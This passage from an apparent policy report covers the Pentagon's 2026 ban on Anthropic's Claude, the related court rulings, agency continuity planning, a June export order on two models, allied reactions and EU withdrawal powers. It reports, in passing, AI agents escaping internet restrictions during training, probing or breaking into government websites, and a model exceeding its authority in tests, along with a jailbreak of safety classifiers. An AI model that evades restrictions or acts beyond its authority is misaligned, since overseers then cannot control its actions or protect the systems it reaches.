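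Judges could defer to officials on whether a threat is serious and still insist on checking three things they can judge well without understanding jailbreaks: whether the statute covers the people restricted, whether the company has seen the unclassified evidence, and whether officials gave the company the same reason they gave everyone else. Under present law, a court can review the statute's coverage only when the violation is plain. It can enforce access to the unclassified evidence through the Fifth Amendment, but it can hardly review inconsistent reasons unless a challenger frames the inconsistency as a claim of retaliation.

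## Keeping government agencies running when a model is withdrawn

A restriction on a model can stop a government agency's work as abruptly as any other customer's. The most complete record of an agency losing a model comes from the Pentagon, which decided in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's Claude within six months. It took more than seven months, and the military was using Claude in a war with Iran for part of that time.

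### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

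The terms already allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its limits on how Claude could be used and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

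On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats seem inconsistent, because one implied that Claude was a danger to the military and the other that the military had to have it. The judge later emphasized this inconsistency.

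At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an instruction to every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He also allowed six months to replace it (Clubic, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Officials had to work out whether to stop using each piece of software immediately or replace it within six months.

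### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth made his formal determination on 3 March under two statutes. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, is a defence procurement law about sensitive military systems. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which lets agencies exclude a supplier from their contracts and subcontracts. Anthropic had to challenge the use of each statute in a different court, and it filed both cases on 9 March.

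| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| First ruling | Blocked, 26 March | Left in force, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by 2 to 1, 25 September |
| Position in late November | Permanently blocked | In force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

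In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction that also covered the president's instruction to agencies. Lin (2026) restored the situation as of 27 February, but neither required the Pentagon to use Claude nor stopped it from changing suppliers. If the military was worried about its chain of command, she wrote, it "could just stop using Claude", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. The government appealed on 2 April, according to TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026).

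The D.C. Circuit was more cautious. In April it set the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. ("Department of War" is the administration's name for the Defense Department.)

Lin's final ruling in August went further than her injunction. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, which violated the First Amendment, and had denied it a hearing. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo that officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to support. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can inspect.

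A month later the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the other statute, FASCSA. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. The court thought the Pentagon's concern was reasonable because a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths, even though nobody had shown that Anthropic meant harm. The dissenting judge thought FASCSA required malicious intent too.

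The refusals are weak evidence of bad faith. The incident appears to be one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic fixed the problem. But a military buyer does not need such proof to avoid a supplier. Thayer (2026) makes the best case for the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product, commanders cannot be sure what capabilities they have.

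That is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to forbid other companies from using the product, as a designation does. The Pentagon also bought from OpenAI, which has similar limits. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts bar mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two companies' clauses may differ in ways that matter to the military, but OpenAI's public description does not show how.

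National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* points out that the court's reading of FASCSA could apply to other American suppliers whose terms conflict with what an agency wants. An agency that chooses a second supplier as a backup therefore has to read that supplier's terms too.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would agree to rehear the case because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

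### What the agencies did

The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and told other contractors not to use the company as a subcontractor, but it also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. Anthropic's lawyers pointed to the contradiction, though any large customer that changes suppliers needs some overlap between the old and the new.

The most important system was Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. Palantir, the company that runs Maven, had built Claude into the platform. Analysts fed satellite images and drone footage from Maven into Claude and other models to identify possible targets, and officials used it to compile one-page briefs for their superiors, according to the BBC report on MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

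More than three months after the ban, the Pentagon was still testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The late-August deadline passed, and on 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying that the Maven work had moved "months ago". Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, also said the change had not disrupted operations.

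Several people told the BBC, however, that in late September the Pentagon was still using Claude for intelligence gathering and in operations against Iran. On 5 October, in answer to the BBC's questions, the Pentagon said it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". The statement came 220 days after Hegseth set the deadline and 39 days after it ran out.

Michael and Sankar both had reasons to make the change sound easy, and the BBC's sources were mostly anonymous. Both accounts could be true if Palantir had moved Maven's standard functions while some units kept Claude for other work. But the 220-day phase-out suggests that the change was not easy. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such models "are not just plug and play".

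Even the October statement may cover less than it seems to. When CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities," according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also excluded supply-chain work and the tasks Anthropic refuses. His answer does not rule out other uses, such as finding flaws in the Pentagon's own software.

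Civilian agencies' responses varied. Lin rejected some claims against individual agencies because those agencies had taken no relevant action or only interim measures. Presumably some officials cancelled accounts within days, while others waited for the courts to act and so had less to reverse.

Two months after the designation, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies bring in new Anthropic models despite its own ban, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. The reason was Mythos's skill at finding software flaws. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment". It is unclear whether the White House issued the guidance, but the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos by June.

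Officials banned a supplier without setting up an exception process, then needed one within weeks. The ban could have included that process from the start, with a named official who could approve a use for a fixed period when no substitute could do the job.

The Pentagon kept operating during the withdrawal largely because it controlled the cut-off. When the replacement was late, it continued using Claude. An agency that loses a model because of an export-control letter or a developer's decision cannot postpone the cut-off until a replacement is ready.

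### The clause against switching off

The president signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June, a week before the June order. One provision requires national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. Agencies must also ensure that no one can disable, degrade or materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes the provision.

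The provision concerns what a company is able to do. If Anthropic merely promised not to switch off a model on its own servers, it would still be able to, and the government could only sue afterwards. A contracting officer who took the wording seriously would probably need terms like these:

- The supplier installs the model's weights on servers the government controls, and the model runs without contacting the supplier's network.
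- The version stays fixed. The supplier may offer an update, but government staff test it and decide when to install it.
- The licence to use the installed version lasts for a set period even if the supplier ends the contract or the two sides are in court.
- Government staff can shut the model down themselves, and the supplier must help in an emergency.

Claude Gov seems to have met much of this already. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to the model once the Pentagon had installed it in a national security system. The D.C. Circuit still upheld the designation. The court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). No supplier could meet that standard, because every developer's training affects what its model will refuse. A more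 useful term would be an acceptance test, in which the agency runs a list of its real tasks on each version before relying on it. The agency would then discover most refusals during testing, while it still had time to complain.

If the developer finds a dangerous fault in a fixed copy, it cannot withdraw or repair the model without permission, so the agency needs people who can judge the warning and act on it quickly. Each extra set of servers is also another place from which someone might steal the weights. These risks may be worth accepting for a system that chooses targets, but API access and a spare supplier would be enough for one that drafts job advertisements.

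The provision names only companies and adversaries, so it doesn't protect an agency from other parts of the government. In June, the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 for the NSA. A copy on the NSA's own servers would probably have kept running, since the letter concerned foreign nationals and the NSA knows the nationality of its staff. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal think tank, told Just Security that the memorandum was "a study in conflicting impulses". The government wants as much commercial AI as it can get, but fears the choices that come with it.

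### The work, in order

An agency first has to list everything that depends on the model. OMB's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 requires most agencies outside defence and intelligence to list their AI uses every year. To prepare for an outage, the list also has to name the model behind each use, including models inside contractors' products. The Pentagon asked some of its contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Such a certificate shows who uses Claude, but not which of the agency's own tasks would stop without it. To find that out, the agency has to ask the people who do the work.

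The next step is to rank uses by how much harm each day without the model would do. OMB's memorandum already identifies "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. That category is based on the danger of a wrong answer, which can differ from the danger of no answer. Errors by a translation tool on a disaster hotline may seem a modest risk, yet losing the tool would affect callers within minutes. A model that helps to score grant applications might pose a high risk if it gives wrong answers, but a two-week outage would do little harm.

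The agency then chooses a substitute for each task, such as another company's model, an older model from the same company, or a person with a form, and tests it on past cases where staff know the right answer. The substitute also has to connect to the same systems. A chatbot in a separate window cannot replace a model that reads incoming files and routes them, however good its answers are. One official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that he could do in 20 minutes with it what took four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil had no API access, could not build agents and could not work inside his inbox.

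Instructions that staff have tuned for one model often work less well on another, and an agency usually cannot move a version that the supplier has customised. The agency should keep its instructions, reference documents and test cases on its own systems, in formats other products can read. In M-25-22, the companion memorandum on buying AI, OMB tells agencies to protect themselves from lock-in, including through the portability of data and models. Neither memorandum governs national security systems, so the Pentagon would have had to write these terms for itself.

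Security authorisation can take longer than all the other steps in replacing a model combined. Before an agency puts sensitive data into a cloud product, officials must approve the product's security, commonly through GSA's FedRAMP programme. Claude had FedRAMP's High authorisation and Pentagon approval for controlled unclassified data. For classified projects, the Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. If a new supplier had to start from nothing, an agency could finish every other step and still be unable to use the new model. The substitute therefore needs to be authorised while the main model is still available.

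An agency also needs to test the original model before returning to it, because the model may have changed. Fable 5 came back with a stricter filter, so a team that switched back without checking might have found its automated repairs failing. Tasks that the substitute did better should stay with it. After a purchasing ban, the agency also needs written confirmation that it may buy again. A court ruling that a ban was unlawful, like Lin's, does not oblige anyone to renew a contract.

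Federal information-security law already requires agencies to plan for the continuity of their information systems, which gives them a legal basis for preparing for a model's withdrawal. But they may struggle to staff this work. CISA, which many civilian agencies would turn to for help, has lost a third of its staff under the current administration, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

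### An illustrative agency

Suppose a civilian agency has 12 workflows that depend on one model, and re-testing each on a substitute takes one team five working days. The agency has three teams. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is useful:

12 workflows × 5 days ÷ 3 teams = 20 working days

If the model became unavailable on the evening of Friday 12 June, the teams would start on Monday 15 June. Allowing for two public holidays, they would finish on 14 July, two weeks after Commerce lifted the June order.

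The table measures the damage in workflow-days (one workflow out of action for one working day). It assumes the model comes back on 1 July, the substitute already has its security authorisation, and a workflow with a tested substitute needs only a half-day check.

| Plan | Workflows running by the end of 30 June | Workflow-days lost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the model to return | 0 | 132 |
| Start testing when the model goes off | 6 | 111 |
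| Test substitutes beforehand | 12, from 16 June | 15 |

Testing in a hurry saves only 21 of the 132 days. Three workflows return after a week and three more return the day before the order ends, but the testing doesn't bring the other six back any sooner. Doing the same 60 team-days of testing earlier would have saved 117 days.

If the agency can't spare three teams, one team can test substitutes for the three most important workflows in 15 working days. Those three would then be running again on the first morning. Because the agency has ranked its workflows by harm, it can leave the grant scoring until later.

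A long ban with notice is much easier to handle. With a six-month phase-out, this agency could do all its testing while the old model still ran, and lose nothing. The Pentagon had a phase-out too and still overran it, which suggests that something other than testing delayed it, perhaps integration with Maven or approvals for classified networks.

The example overstates the danger of the June order in one respect, because Fable 5 was too new for any agency to have 12 workflows on it, and the older Claude models still worked. An order against a model that agencies had used for a year would be closer to the situation in the table.

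### Paying for two suppliers

Michael told reporters that the Pentagon's dependence on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, since any supplier can fall behind its rivals. The military now uses several models. He said Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT models to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. If staff use a second supplier every week alongside the first, they find its problems in ordinary work and keep it ready without special drills.

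But an agency with two suppliers has to pay for a second contract and a second security authorisation, train staff on both products, and repeat the tests every few months as models change. In the example, preparing substitutes beforehand saves 96 workflow-days compared with starting after the cut-off. If a lost workflow-day costs the agency and the public $10,000, the saving is $960,000 per event. A standby costing $480,000 a year would then be worth having if the agency expected such an event at least once every two years. At $2,000 a day, the standby would cost more than it saved even if the event happened every year. Most agencies should therefore probably keep a tested standby for a few urgent tasks and accept some delay on the rest.

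The second supplier also has to be one that the same event would not remove. In June, officials asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still off, so frontier models from two companies could become unavailable in the same month. An older model from the same company would have covered an agency in June but not after the February ban, which applied to everything Anthropic sold. Sankar argues that institutions should be able to switch models and hold the weights themselves when necessary, and he says the Pentagon now uses some models with published weights, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. His company sells a platform for switching models, so he has a commercial interest in this argument, but he is right that nobody can withdraw a copy the agency already has. Such a model may be weaker than the one it replaces, but for a benefits office with people waiting, a weaker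 model that keeps running is more useful than a better one that might be back in three weeks.

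## What abrupt withdrawal does to firms, customers and allied countries

Anthropic switched Fable 5 off just over three days after it went on sale, and it stayed off for eighteen days. Ordinary customers could go back to the model they had used the week before, so most of them probably lost little. The order did more harm to foreign institutions that were using Mythos to look for flaws in their own systems. Hardly anyone has published figures on these losses, and most of the evidence is notices, complaints and predictions from the first week.

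### Anthropic

Anthropic has not said how much revenue it lost. The order came days after the company filed to go public, as DW noted, so investors had particular reason to worry about its foreign sales. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote that the controls were "not great news for U.S. tech firms" if they proved more than temporary, according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026). They did prove temporary, though Lutnick kept the power to reimpose them.

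The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's models. Until the order ended, any foreign engineer who worked on Fable 5's safeguards could not test the model that needed repair. Anthropic has not published the number of employees affected.

In the month before the launch, Anthropic had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards. After the order, the new classifier and the promised joint research added to that work. Anthropic would have done some of this anyway, since it expected people to find jailbreaks, but it had to work on the government's schedule and presumably delayed other projects.

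### Cloud platforms and resellers

AWS sells Claude through Bedrock, its service for renting other companies' models. It told Bedrock customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions", and that other models, including Opus 4.8, still worked. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), a copy of the status notice, gives the time as 1:26 a.m. on 13 June and classes the incident as "minor". The time is probably in UTC, which would make it 9:26 p.m. on Friday in Washington, four hours after the letter arrived.

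AWS could tell customers what to use instead, but it gave no date for the models' return. It referred them to Anthropic's statement for further details, but Anthropic didn't know the date either.

GitHub, which offers Claude in its Copilot coding assistant, added a note to its blog post from three days earlier announcing Fable 5. It had been introducing the model gradually, and business customers could use it only if an administrator turned it on (GitHub, 2026). Many companies may therefore never have had Fable 5 in Copilot, which would have limited the damage. The model also disappeared from parts of Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to HubSite 365's *M365 Copilot* (2026).

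Restoring the models took longer than lifting the order. Classmethod, a Japanese company that resells Claude, tried Fable 5 on Bedrock on 1 July. *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that requests through the American route worked, but three attempts through the global route failed, and a request from Tokyo produced an error about data retention. Classmethod's list of active regions did not include Stockholm, one of the two Bedrock regions where AWS had offered the model at launch (Yun, 2026). This was one company's test on the first day, and some of the faults may have had nothing to do with the order. Still, software used by customers in Europe or Japan could have been unable to reach Fable 5 even after its return was announced.

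### Customers

The best record of the cut-off comes from Simon Willison, a software developer who wrote a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model answered shortly before 9:58 p.m. Washington time, but at 9:59 it returned an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8. A person can switch models in seconds, but an automated program stops unless somebody has already programmed it to do so.

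Some customers may have depended on Fable 5 without choosing it, because their software automatically adopts the newest model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check which of their tools were still sending requests to the suspended models, and to record when access stopped and what they used instead. It also warned that a substitute might need its own review, since a company may have promised its clients particular tests or data-handling rules.

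Fable 5's data retention rule also complicated switching back. Anthropic keeps users' prompts and the model's answers for up to thirty days to look for abuse, which it doesn't do for the other Claude models on GitHub. A company that switched to Opus 4.8 in June therefore had to decide again in July whether it could accept the rule.

The research firm Gartner called the order the first time a government had blocked a model that customers were already using, and warned that it probably would not be the last, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). It is hard to tell whether customers took the warning seriously, because there is no public count of how many added a second supplier, moved work to a rival or delayed adopting Fable 5 after it returned.

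### Contracts and insurance

A customer's claim for compensation depends first on the contract. Developers' terms usually let them suspend or retire a model, and many commercial contracts excuse a company that can't perform because of a government order. Anthropic would have a good defence against a claim from a foreign customer. Its defence against an American customer with only American staff would be weaker, because the letter did not forbid Anthropic to serve that customer, though Anthropic could answer that it had no reliable way to identify such customers. Legion LegalTech's claim to a contractual right to use Fable 5 never reached a ruling.

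Software firms that build on a model have made promises to their own customers. A firm that sold access to Fable 5 by name could not deliver it after 12 June, while one that sold a code-review tool could switch to Opus 4.8 and perhaps owe its customers nothing. If a developer withdraws a model by choice, neither the developer nor the software firm can cite a government order as the reason, so the suspension terms in their contracts matter more.

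Insurance may not help much. Business-interruption policies generally require physical damage. Cyber policies often cover an outage at a technology supplier, but typically only if a hack or technical failure caused it and it outlasts a waiting period of several hours. Many also exclude losses caused by government action. A customer that switched models within an hour would also have little loss to claim.

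Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that Brian Hengesbaugh of the law firm Baker McKenzie advised companies to include the loss of an AI model in their continuity plans. This planning is likely to help most companies more than an insurance claim would.

### Security teams and the open letter

Fable 5 was never an ideal tool for defenders because its classifiers blocked much security work. Defenders also lost a specialised tool, Mythos 5, though some of its vetted users still had its predecessor, Mythos Preview. The security company Dragos and the network-equipment maker Cisco confirmed that they had kept Mythos Preview, according to National Technology News' *Anthropic leaves select firms with Mythos access*. The order did not mention that model by name, so other users were unsure whether they would keep it.

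Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026) that companies had been using Mythos to find flaws and test their defences before attackers caught up. The restriction left them less time to do this. She also warned that banning foreign nationals from using a model can split a security team of mixed nationality and push people toward workarounds their employer can't see.

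Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised the open letter to Lutnick and Cairncross on 14 June. It had 126 signatures when SC Media counted, including those of at least 26 current or former security chiefs and 21 chief executives. Two days after its publication, Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) put the number at nearly 150. The signatories made four main points:

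- Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely good.
- The jailbreak only enabled people to review code for security, which is ordinary defensive work.
- Published Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, and China's government probably has better models that it has not published.
- Officials should base restrictions on scientific evidence and keep them to the minimum that public safety requires.

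Some opponents of the order also criticized the letter. The security specialist Davi Ottenheimer accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier described as a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security startup, said that the letter's statements contradicted each other and that most defenders had no access to Mythos anyway.

Korman has a point. Defenders could switch to GPT-5.5 and lose little if Fable 5 was no better than its rivals at finding flaws. If it was much better, defenders lost more, but so did any attacker who had a working jailbreak. The signatories could still reasonably object to the precedent. Stamos told Axios that the government had in effect decided "American models can't do defensive security research".

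That prediction went too far, since both models came back, but Fable 5 returned with a filter that blocks more ordinary debugging. A cyber lawyer's early prediction looks even less accurate. Speaking anonymously to Bloomberg Government, the lawyer asked why a developer would cooperate with officials after this, but within three weeks Anthropic had promised officials more access than before, possibly because it feared another order.

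### Foreign partners

Around 200 institutions in 15 countries had access to Mythos Preview, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*, citing Bloomberg, reports that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access after the US order while Cisco and Dragos kept theirs. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* concludes that the export rule, rather than merit, determined who kept the model.

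Former White House adviser Dean Ball pointed out that allied governments had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities in critical systems. Just Security noted the irony that the order made Anthropic do to America's allies what the president's 5 June memorandum was meant to stop any company from doing to the United States.

Foreign partners also waited longer than the American institutions that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June. On 1 July Anthropic announced that access to both models was back, but did not say whether this included every foreign partner. ENISA's loss of access could have lasted less than three weeks or much longer. A flaw that Mythos would have found might have gone unfixed in that time, but nobody has identified one.

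### What allied leaders said

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was among the calmest to respond. "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," he said before the G7 summit, but he added that Canada would be at fault if it did not diversify. French president Emmanuel Macron called the US response "strictly nationalist". According to *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026), Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, said the response showed that Washington saw Europe as an enemy.

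British MP Al Carns said that UK hospitals had been piloting the model. None of the reports names a hospital, and a pilot that began after the release could have lasted three days at most. His complaint was really about what would happen if hospitals had come to rely on the model.

A White House spokesman replied that the administration was working with industry on security concerns that affected both the United States and its allies. That does not explain why the order treated Canada like China. The risk of disguised accounts might explain it, but that explanation would not have reassured Canadians much.

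### Purchasing and policy

France made the clearest purchasing announcement. On 16 June, four days after the order, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said the country would adopt a model based on technology from Mistral, a French AI company. He also announced that the domestic intelligence agency had chosen the French firm ChapsVision to replace the American company Palantir. Lecornu cited the events of "recent days", but a government can hardly choose and vet an intelligence supplier in four days, so the order probably affected the timing and justification of the announcement more than the decision itself.

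Europe's main policy response also predates the June order, although politicians used the order to argue for it. The European Commission proposed its technology sovereignty package on 3 June, with a target of about €422 billion in investment over ten years and a plan to triple data-centre capacity in five to seven years. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports that the Commission had not settled how to pay for the package. Only about 10% of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard for European control.

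At the summit, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partner" scheme for access to the most advanced models but disclosed few details. The Edge Singapore reported that a draft statement seen by Bloomberg promised only to "further discuss" AI's opportunities and risks.

Companies outside the United States hoped to win new business. Joelle Pineau, chief AI scientist at the Canadian developer Cohere, said her company was getting significant interest from abroad. She works for a competitor, however, and that interest may not lead to sales. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Axios that Chinese models with published weights would be an attractive backup for some uses. He also thought no other country was close enough to the United States in chips and data centres to make Washington reconsider. If he is right, allies may resent their dependence for years without being able to end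 it.

Evidence of a lasting shift would have to come from comparing the contracts signed, workloads moved and money spent since June with what governments had already planned, rather than from that week's quotations.

### When a developer stops its own work

OpenAI's pauses in August and September offer a comparison, although they mostly affected models that customers did not yet have. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks, after the Hugging Face attack. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). These precautions concerned GPT-6 Astra, which began to reach customers on 3 September.

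The second pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference with tool use means running a finished model that can act through other software, such as a web browser. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) attributes the pause to the September incident, while *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (Associated Press, 2026) links it to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

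A few days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

| Restriction | Notice to users | What stopped | Reason given | Effect on existing users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order | Hours at most | Two released models | Foreign military intelligence in the letter, a jailbreak in briefings | Lost Fable 5 for 18 days |
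| OpenAI, August | Announced after it began | Some training | Stronger controls after the Hugging Face attack | No reported loss of service |
| OpenAI, September | None reported | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | An agent escaped its internet limits | Unclear for tool use |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Days or weeks before the planned release | A future release | The model exceeded its authority in tests | A delay |

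OpenAI's reasons were clearer than the government's, because an engineer could tell from them what had gone wrong, which nobody could do from Lutnick's letter. The scope of the September pause was less clear. A customer who read only the key sentence could not know whether "our most capable models" included the one it was paying for, and press reports treated the pause as one in training. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, so the company itself would decide whether it had fixed the problem.

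Users suffered less mainly because OpenAI stopped most of this work before users depended on it. That is a good reason to test before release, but it is weak evidence on whether companies handle withdrawals better than governments. A fair comparison would need a case in which a developer chose to pull a widely used model overnight.

### What better preparation could have prevented

Any restriction on Fable 5 would have cut off some users and sent engineers back to work on the safeguards. The new filter would block legitimate requests regardless of who had demanded the filter. A ban on foreign users would also have angered allies, even if officials had worded it carefully.

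But the fourteen days that American institutions spent without Mythos 5 look avoidable. The administration had approved a list of trusted organisations for the earlier version, and no public account mentions a technical change to Mythos 5 before Lutnick restored it to them. He could have exempted the approved American organisations in his first letter. Officials might answer that they had stopped trusting the list after Anthropic's later additions, but that was a much stronger reason to check the additions than to cut off American institutions they had already approved.

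It is harder to say how much improvisation hurt Fable 5's American customers. Anthropic could not have built a nationality check with a few more hours' notice, but a narrower order might have helped. Anthropic now sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, and in June it could perhaps have sent all coding requests there while it repaired the filter. That would have inconvenienced programmers but let everyone else keep using Fable 5. The public record does not show whether Anthropic and the government discussed this option.

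Officials could also have given the cloud platforms an explanation to pass on to customers and a date for the next decision. Even "we will review this on 26 June" would have helped a customer decide whether to rebuild its software around another model or wait.

### The government's case for speed

Officials called the controls a last resort. A later fix could not have recovered any attack tools a foreign spy had already obtained. Lutnick described the following weeks as joint work to "analyze and approve" the model, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*.

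The best argument for acting quickly is that withdrawing a model causes the least disruption when it is new. On 12 June few organisations had built anything important on Fable 5, and their older models still worked. The same order in October would have interrupted four months of work. Officials who suspect a serious fault have some reason to act in the first week, even on incomplete evidence.

The short duration is a less convincing defence, because nobody knew on 12 June that the models would be back in eighteen days. The absence of a known attack does not show whether the order prevented one, since no attack would be seen whether the order had stopped one or none was coming. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models suggests that the order prevented little.

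To weigh the benefit against the cost, an outsider would need several figures that nobody has published:

- how many organisations used Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June, and how many of their requests failed afterwards
- how much revenue Anthropic and its resellers lost, and how much they later recovered
- how many hours engineers spent on the repair, and what work they postponed
- how often the new filter blocks harmless requests
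- when each foreign partner regained Mythos, and which flaws it found later than it otherwise would have

Anthropic and the cloud platforms could get most of these from their own records. The foreign partners have a good reason to keep their part secret, because attackers could also use a list of flaws the partners found late to decide where to look.

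## Powers and procedures in the EU, the UK, China and Australia

The European Union has the most detailed public procedure for taking an AI model off the market, and the European Commission has been able to use it since 2 August 2026. Britain, China and Australia would have to rely on laws about civil emergencies, online services or cyberattacks. Australia's government found out in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its websites almost three months earlier. Its officials' emails, now public, show what caused much of the delay.

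### The EU sequence for general-purpose models

The AI Act puts the Commission, rather than national regulators, in charge of companies that provide general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office does most of the work, in up to five steps:

1. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists may send the AI Office a reasoned "qualified alert". The panel must suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the Union, or that it is powerful enough to count as a model with systemic risk.
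2. Under Article 91, the Commission may ask the provider for documents and other information. It must give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer.
3. Under Article 92, the AI Office may test the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It may do so if the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 92* explains that it can appoint outside experts and request access through an API or to the source code.
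4. Under Article 93, the Commission may request that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
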